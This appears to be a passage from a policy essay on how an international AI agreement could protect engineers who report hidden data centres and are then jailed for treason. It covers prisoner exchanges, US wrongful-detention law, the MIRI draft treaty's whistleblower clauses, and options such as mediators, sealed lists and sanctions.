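The worry that exchanges encourage future arrests depends on governments arresting people partly to trade them. A state that jails an AI treaty reporter wants to silence the reporter and frighten colleagues who might do the same. It would make the arrest even if no foreign government had ever given anything up for a prisoner. In the invented example, the two governments would still be 40 apart if the harm from future arrests were set to zero. The main danger for a reporter is therefore that no government will offer what the jailing state demands.

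Trading for reporters' release could still do some harm. A state that knew a foreign government would offer a lot for them might start accusing engineers who had merely been in touch with foreigners. It might also seek longer sentences, as East German prosecutors seem to have done when money was at stake. If exchanges made prison less of a deterrent, the state could try to compensate with harsher punishment. Chinese law already allows the death penalty for passing secrets abroad in the most serious cases.

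Publishing the reporter's evidence would weaken one of the jailing government's reasons for demanding so much in return. If the world already knew about the hidden data centre, the harm the reporter could do by talking might fall from 30 to 5 in the example. The least the jailing government would accept would then fall from 80 to 55, which is still more than the 35 on offer. The other government might also care less about the reporter once it had the evidence, as may have happened with Vanunu.

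A reporter can become a bargaining chip even if the state did not arrest them for that purpose. *Hostage taking or hostage making?* disputes the view that states plan these cases from the start or that observers can recognise them soon after an arrest. When a foreign ministry asks about a jailed engineer, it shows that it values the engineer. This could start a negotiation that the jailing state had not intended, but it could also lead that state to demand more, as Scholz feared with Krasikov. A government seeking a reporter's release cannot keep its interest secret for long, because it has to name the person it wants.

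### Whose release governments seek

The gap between the two prices also depends on how much a foreign government values the reporter. Governments put their own citizens first, and American law does so explicitly. The Levinson Act of 2020 requires the secretary of state to review the cases of "United States nationals" detained abroad and decide whether the detention is unlawful or wrongful.

According to the U.S. Code, the definition of a national includes lawful permanent residents with "significant ties to the United States". A Chinese engineer with a green card and a family in California might therefore qualify, even though China would treat the engineer as purely Chinese. Gao Zhan, the sociologist whom China released in 2001, was in a similar position. An engineer who had never lived in the United States would not qualify.

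The act, as printed by FindLaw, lists eleven criteria that the secretary may consider. An AI treaty reporter's case would fit some of them well. The jailing state's courts may lack independence, the trial may fall short of due process, prison conditions may be inhumane, and release would probably require American diplomacy. Independent organisations might also doubt the prisoner's guilt.

The reporter's case also fits other criteria badly. The state would not have jailed the reporter for being American or, in most cases, to win concessions from Washington. Reporting to an inspectorate is not clearly an exercise of the freedoms the act names, which are press freedom, religious freedom and the right to assemble. Evidence of innocence would be hard to find if the reporter had sent secret records abroad and local law made that a crime. Nationality is the main obstacle, and these other problems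 need not disqualify the reporter, because the secretary judges the circumstances as a whole and, according to Richards, the government does not necessarily treat every criterion as mandatory.

If the secretary finds a detention wrongful, responsibility passes from the consular service, which in most cases does not argue for a prisoner's release, to the presidential envoy for hostages, who does. The secretary must tell four congressional committees within 14 days. The family can get help with travel to Washington and mental health care, and the prisoner can get up to five years of medical support after returning. But the act does not let anyone sue the government for failing to help, so even an American reporter could not treat it as a guarantee.

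President Donald Trump's order of 5 September 2025, *Strengthening Efforts to Protect U.S. Nationals from Wrongful Detention Abroad*, added a way to punish the jailing state. It allows the secretary of state to label a country a "State Sponsor of Wrongful Detention", which can lead to sanctions, visa bans, export restrictions, cuts in aid and a ban on using American passports to travel there. In the model, these penalties make holding a prisoner less attractive.

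One clause of the order covers a pattern of unjust detention of "third country nationals" in cases where the United States has a national interest. The order does not define the term, which normally means people from neither the United States nor the country that holds them. By that meaning, the clause would cover a Frenchman imprisoned in Russia but not a Russian imprisoned there. Congress wrote a similar label into law that December without this clause. All the grounds for designation in the U.S. Code's *Designation of a foreign country as a State Sponsor* concern American nationals or risks to them.

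That law also required the secretary to tell Congress within 60 days whether six countries, including Russia, China and Belarus, deserved the label. Iran was the first country to receive it, in February 2026, followed by Afghanistan in March. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's statement on Iran, quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration labels Iran a state sponsor of wrongful detention*, mentioned "citizens of other nations" as well as Americans. His statement on Afghanistan, quoted in RFE/RL's *US Adds Afghanistan To New Blacklist Over Taliban's 'Wrongful Detention' Of Americans*, similarly mentioned "other foreign nationals". The quoted parts of the statements did not mention Iranians or Afghans jailed by their own governments.

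According to Richards, the United States is the only country that has put criteria for wrongful detention into law, so Britain and Germany have no equivalent of the Levinson Act. The Soufan Center's *Citizens for Leverage* (2023) lists both among the countries whose nationals have been victims in publicly reported cases. The British government does not normally help dual nationals in the country of their other nationality, though it can make exceptions. A reporter jailed at home might therefore not get help even with a British passport.

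The European Union's guidelines on human rights defenders, first adopted in 2004, apply more directly to people jailed by their own state. They encourage European diplomats to raise defenders' cases, observe their trials and visit them in detention. A reporter who had exposed a broken AI agreement might persuade diplomats that the disclosure was human rights work, but the guidelines do not commit any government to offer a prisoner or money in return for a release.

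Governments have nonetheless bargained for people who were not their nationals. Germany asked for Russian dissidents in 2024, Britain took in Sutyagin in 2010, and John Coale has negotiated for hundreds of Belarusians. The law neither required nor prevented these efforts.

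## Whether an AI agreement could provide for the release of jailed reporters

Governments have bargained for the release of other countries' citizens, but no treaty required the jailing state to free them. An AI agreement could include such a duty, and one published draft partly does. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

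Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest AI training runs and monitors all sizeable groups of AI chips. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body under the council would collect information about compliance.

### What the MIRI draft promises

Article X, paragraph 2 protects anyone who in good faith gives the coalition or a member state credible information about a violation, such as an undeclared data centre. Members must "prohibit and prevent" retaliation against reporters, and against relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk. Retaliation includes criminal action, imprisonment and restriction of movement. Members must also offer reporters and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, provide safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate secure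 transit.

The paragraph has no exception for treason or state secrets, so a prosecution under Russia's Article 275 or China's Article 111 would seem to violate it if the state brought the case because of the report. But the paragraph covers only reports to the coalition or a member government, so it would not protect someone who went to a newspaper, as Mordechai Vanunu did.

No clause in the draft agreement deals expressly with a person already convicted. The ban on imprisonment does not end with a verdict, so a lawyer could argue that the state breaks the agreement for as long as it holds the reporter, and that international law requires it to stop. But the draft does not require a release, set a deadline for one or specify where the prisoner would go. Travel documents and secure transit would help her only after her release. The 1951 Refugee Convention, which Scher and colleagues suggest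 as a possible basis for asylum, covers only people outside their own country.

Under Article XI, a member that suspects a violation can complain to the state concerned, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the dispute continues and the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which may include military strikes, but Article XII limits these to preventing the development or deployment of superintelligence. Article XI does not require a state to free a jailed reporter, though sanctions might persuade it to.

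### What other proposals offer

Other proposals also rely on asylum and secure communication. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests asylum guarantees and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and estimates that governments could set up such a programme in under a year. It also recommends that inspectors interview AI workers in neutral settings, with guarantees of the workers' safety. The MIRI draft is weaker on this point because it lets a researcher's own government oversee the interview.

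*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more doubtful. It warns that a state might block or alter a reporter's messages as well as punish the reporter. Its precautions include giving every employee an equally long visit with the inspectors, so that a long conversation does not reveal who is reporting. It lists asylum or refugee status as a possible incentive, but questions whether incentives would be enough if a state worked hard to keep its employees loyal and limit what each of them knew.

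A newer paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), puts whistleblowers first among the ways to discover covert projects. Scher suggests extending asylum to their families and paying rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. His entry on whistleblowers does not mention those who are imprisoned.

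*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) argues that an international whistleblower programme would make cheating less attractive, because other countries would be more likely to find out. But the better the programme works, the more reason a cheating state has to frighten its engineers, and the more it gains from keeping a reporter in jail to deter others.

### An engineer reports a hidden data centre

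Suppose an engineer maintains the cooling system at a site with 10,000 AI chips that her government has not declared. The MIRI draft requires monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, and bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations. If the chips at her site match the H100 and run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they will pass that limit in just under three days. The engineer sends cooling and electricity records to the technical body through its anonymous channel, and her government has a seat on the council.

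A reporter may already be in danger under the draft agreement. Paragraph 2 of Article X requires the technical body to protect her identity, but paragraph 4 requires it to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. If she is American or Chinese, her own government will get the records. Few people could have copied them, so investigators might identify her even if her name is missing. The draft does not specify which paragraph takes priority. An exception for information that could identify a reporter would help, although the accused government could then complain that it had no chance to examine the evidence.

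The police arrest her, and prosecutors charge her with treason.

### Whether she is a reporter or a spy

A jailed reporter's government can accept that the agreement bans retaliation but say she is a spy whom it would have prosecuted whatever her documents showed. It can then try her in secret.

The draft makes it easier to accuse reporters of being foreign agents because it lets them go directly to a foreign government. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, building on their intelligence services, so an engineer who contacted American verification officials might be dealing with the CIA. The draft also forbids members to interfere with one another's "national technical means" of verification, but its definition covers only satellites, signals and other remote sensing, not human agents. Because the draft protects reporters but not agents, a reporter's government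 has a strong reason to call her an agent.

A reporter's defence is stronger if she dealt only with the technical body, took no money and followed no instructions. Inspectors will be tempted to ask her for more documents, but if she collects them on request, she will be acting much more like an agent. They could instead ask her only to explain what she has already sent. They would get less evidence, but other governments could then truthfully deny that she had worked for them, as American officials did in Anatoly Shcharansky's case.

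### Who decides

The draft does not let the engineer bring a case herself. Another member would have to complain on her behalf, and the council would then need a consensus to find that her government had jailed a reporter. Her government could block that consensus. It could also block a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of a suspected site that might prove her right, because that requires consensus too.

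The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft's inspections are modelled, has the opposite rule. An inspection demanded by a state goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council vote to stop it. Even so, Scher notes that no state has ever demanded one.

The engineer would be better off if her country had joined the agreement but had no seat on the council. Russia, for example, would not have a seat at first. The United States and China could then rule against her government without its vote if both wanted to.

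Washington and Beijing are unlikely to agree to take away the accused state's vote, since each would lose its veto. They might more readily accept a panel of judges whom both had approved in advance. Scher similarly suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. The panel would decide only whether the engineer had reported in good faith and whether her information was credible, not whether she had broken her country's secrecy law, which she probably had.

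Recent diplomacy is discouraging even for a panel of this kind. Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian leaders declared that state consent was of "paramount importance" and that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies "must not abuse their jurisdiction". A panel created by the agreement would have its members' consent, but these three governments are wary of international judges. The panel would also need a short deadline. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in Igor Sutyagin's favour more than eleven years after his arrest, and by then he had left prison.

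### What a confession would do to her evidence

The government might offer to free the engineer if she signs a statement that a foreign service paid her to forge the records. Sutyagin signed his confession within two hours. If she signed, the government could use her statement to argue that there was nothing to inspect.

Inspectors could limit the damage by comparing her records with other evidence, such as thermal images of the site, electricity purchases and chip shipments. They should do this as soon as her report arrives, because her government could move the chips after arresting her. The agreement could also state that nothing a reporter signs in custody counts as evidence about the alleged violation. The UN Convention against Torture already has a narrower rule, which excludes statements obtained by torture.

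Even under such a rule, her government might offer to free her if the complaining state dropped its complaint. A foreign government that cared about her might be tempted to accept, and the data centre would keep running.

### Prison terms and the pace of AI

Past treason prisoners waited between about two months and 20 years for release. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI had advanced in five years from systems that could not hold a conversation to systems that could solve hard exam questions. Andrei Aliaksandrau spent more than five years in custody in Belarus. Scher and colleagues also estimated that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Vladimir Kara-Murza was in custody more than four times that long, even though his release was quick by the standards of past exchanges.

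An engineer who can testify only after her release will almost certainly be too late to stop the training run she reported. Inspectors therefore need her full account before anyone arrests her.

Fast progress in AI might make her release easier, however. AI chips usually become obsolete within a few years, and new training methods replace old ones. In the bargaining model, a state demands less for a prisoner as the harm she could do by talking falls. That harm might take two or three years to fall for an AI researcher, compared with decades for someone who knows how to build a nuclear weapon.

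But the agreement would slow this process. The MIRI draft bans research into better training methods and chips, so if it worked, a secret method would stay valuable for longer. Much of what the engineer knows would not go out of date quickly anyway. Ways of hiding a data centre remain useful as long as inspectors are looking for one. Israel was still restricting Vanunu in the early 2020s because of what he had learned at Dimona before 1986.

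The jailing state would also still value keeping her in jail as a deterrent. In the invented example, it would demand 50 for her release even if she could do no further harm by talking, and the other government would offer only 35. That offer might shrink too, since old secrets are worth less to everyone.

Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A hidden project would then employ fewer people, so each would be easier to identify as the source of a report. On balance, fast progress in AI might help a researcher whose main secret was a training method, but probably not an engineer who had revealed a hidden site.

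### A duty to send the prisoner to a third state

The agreement could require a state to hand over a jailed reporter and her family to a neutral country within, say, 30 days of a ruling by the panel. The state would not have to pardon her or admit a mistake, and she would not have to confess. The state's leaders could tell the public they had expelled a traitor. China did something similar when it sent dissidents abroad on medical parole and let their convictions stand.

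An AI agreement could include a clause requiring members to release, by a set date, anyone jailed for treason after reporting a violation. Other governments could then demand a reporter's release without offering anything in exchange, and a refusal after that date would be a clear breach. But a government willing to hide a data centre might ignore the deadline, and nobody outside the country could force it to release her. It could also avoid the clause by charging her with fraud instead of treason. Some governments would refuse to join an agreement that limited their treason prosecutions in advance.

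The clause could also lead to forced exile. To prevent this, a neutral official could ask the engineer in private, with a lawyer present, whether she wanted to leave. Sutyagin had no such opportunity. If the engineer chose to stay, the state would have to free her at home, where it could easily arrest her again.

### A neutral mediator

A mediator could start work on the day of the arrest, without waiting for the panel, and carry offers that either government could later deny making. The East German lawyer Wolfgang Vogel did this for decades, although he was not neutral.

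The UN secretary-general once settled a dispute over prisoners. In July 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland, and New Zealand jailed two of them. A year later the secretary-general ruled that New Zealand should transfer them to a French military base on a Pacific atoll for three years. France took both home early, and an arbitration tribunal later found that it had broken the agreement. The ruling came quickly because both governments had asked for it. The prisoners were also foreign agents whom France wanted back, whereas a state that has jailed its own engineer may see no reason to negotiate.

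A mediator's main weakness is having nothing to offer, so someone else must still supply a counterpart prisoner or another concession. The head of the technical body would be a poor mediator, because the council appoints that official and can recall them.

### A sealed list of names

West Germany's card index helped officials ask for prisoners by name. An AI agreement could provide for a similar but more secret index. A trustee outside the coalition would keep a file on each reporter who consented to being listed, with her name, a family contact and her wishes about exile and publicity. The trustee would open the file if she missed an agreed date for making contact.

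Foreign governments could then ask for her release before her trial, even if the trial was as quick and anonymous as Russian treason trials now tend to be. A dated entry would also show that she had registered as a reporter before her arrest, making it harder for her government to claim that other countries had invented the story afterwards.

Someone could steal the list and identify every reporter on it, and regular contact with the trustee might leave traces that police could find. The trustee could reduce the first risk by encrypting the files and splitting the keys between two countries. The technical body could not safely keep the list under the present draft, because paragraph 4 would require it to share the names with the United States and China. Even so, a sealed list may be the most practical of these options, because it is cheap and the jailing state does not have to agree to anything.

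### Citizenship granted beforehand

All four treason prisoners freed at Ankara had a second passport, so a foreign government might give reporters citizenship in advance. That government would then have a stronger reason to ask for their release, and the United States would also have a legal process for doing so.

But a secret passport would be strong evidence for the prosecution. It could also cost an engineer her security clearance and with it her access to the site. China would not recognise the second citizenship, and Britain does not normally help dual nationals imprisoned in their other country. The Ankara prisoners' passports may have helped them more because some of the prisoners had lived abroad or had family there. An engineer with a new passport and no ties to the country that issued it might get less help.

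A better version would take effect only after an arrest. A country could pass a law to treat any jailed reporter protected by the agreement as one of its own nationals when deciding whose release to seek. The United States has passed special laws for foreigners with valuable knowledge before. Scher and colleagues cite a 1949 law that lets in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Those laws let people settle in the United States but did not commit the government to getting anyone out of prison.

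### Sanctions relief tied to release

Belarus freed Aliaksandrau in a group release in return for sanctions relief, so a reporter's supporters may not need a prisoner to trade for her. An AI agreement could provide for sanctions on any state that jails a reporter, to be lifted once she is free and, if she wants to leave, abroad.

These sanctions would have to be separate from any penalty for the data centre, or the state could escape punishment for its violation by releasing the person who exposed it. The coalition should not offer advanced chips in return for her freedom, although China would probably welcome them. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Relaxing those rules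 would give the jailing state more computing power, possibly for another hidden site.

The incentives are better if the sanctions begin only when the state jails a reporter, because releasing her can then only restore what the state had before. But under the MIRI draft, a state on the council could block a call for sanctions against itself. Other countries would then have to act outside the agreement, and the United States and China can both retaliate severely against countries that sanction them.

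### The danger of promising rescue

Each of these options could make a reporter look like a recruit. Scher and colleagues warn that people may see financial rewards for reporting as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". A promise of rescue is less suspicious than a payment, but intelligence services make the same promise to their agents, so a prosecutor could present it as part of a contract.

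A release provision could also tempt people to take risks they do not understand. West Germany's purchases of prisoners made fleeing East Germany seem less risky, but they did free tens of thousands of people. By contrast, a Russian jailed for treason who has no second passport has little chance of being exchanged. An office that encouraged engineers to report without telling them this would be misleading them.

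Some people might invent violations so they could emigrate, much as some East Germans provoked their own arrest. The draft requires good faith and credible information, which should exclude most false reports, though checking them would take inspectors' time.

A state could also set traps. FSB officers have posed online as members of units fighting for Ukraine, and a security service could just as easily imitate an AI inspectorate. Scher proposes sting operations against researchers willing to join covert projects. Engineers who knew the authorities were running such operations might distrust a genuine reporting channel.

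An agreement that promised reporters nothing would deter honest ones as well as reckless ones. The safest promise would cover only what the receiving governments control. They could promise to ask for a jailed reporter by name within a week, support her family and keep raising her case, while telling her plainly that they might not win her release.

### What the US–China dialogue can carry

On 25 September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments, which largely match except that only the White House calls AI "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage mentions people who report violations.

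On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit nine days later, Xi Jinping called for cooperation against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control.

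President Donald Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". He gave no details of what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Because the two countries have not yet agreed on rules, an engineer who told the other government about a dangerous training run today would have no violation to report and no treaty to cite in her defence.

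Outside experts expect the incident channel to deal with accidents and attacks. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo gives the example of an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country. He thinks the channel would need technical staff and an agreed threshold for alerts. He also thinks that whether it survived a crisis would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Those staff might be able to pass on a question about a jailed engineer. But they would have no authority to negotiate, and a quarrel over an alleged spy could make both governments more reluctant to use the channel in an emergency.

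Prisoners' cases currently go through the leaders and their aides, and even so the seismologist Youlin Chen, an American citizen, has not been freed.
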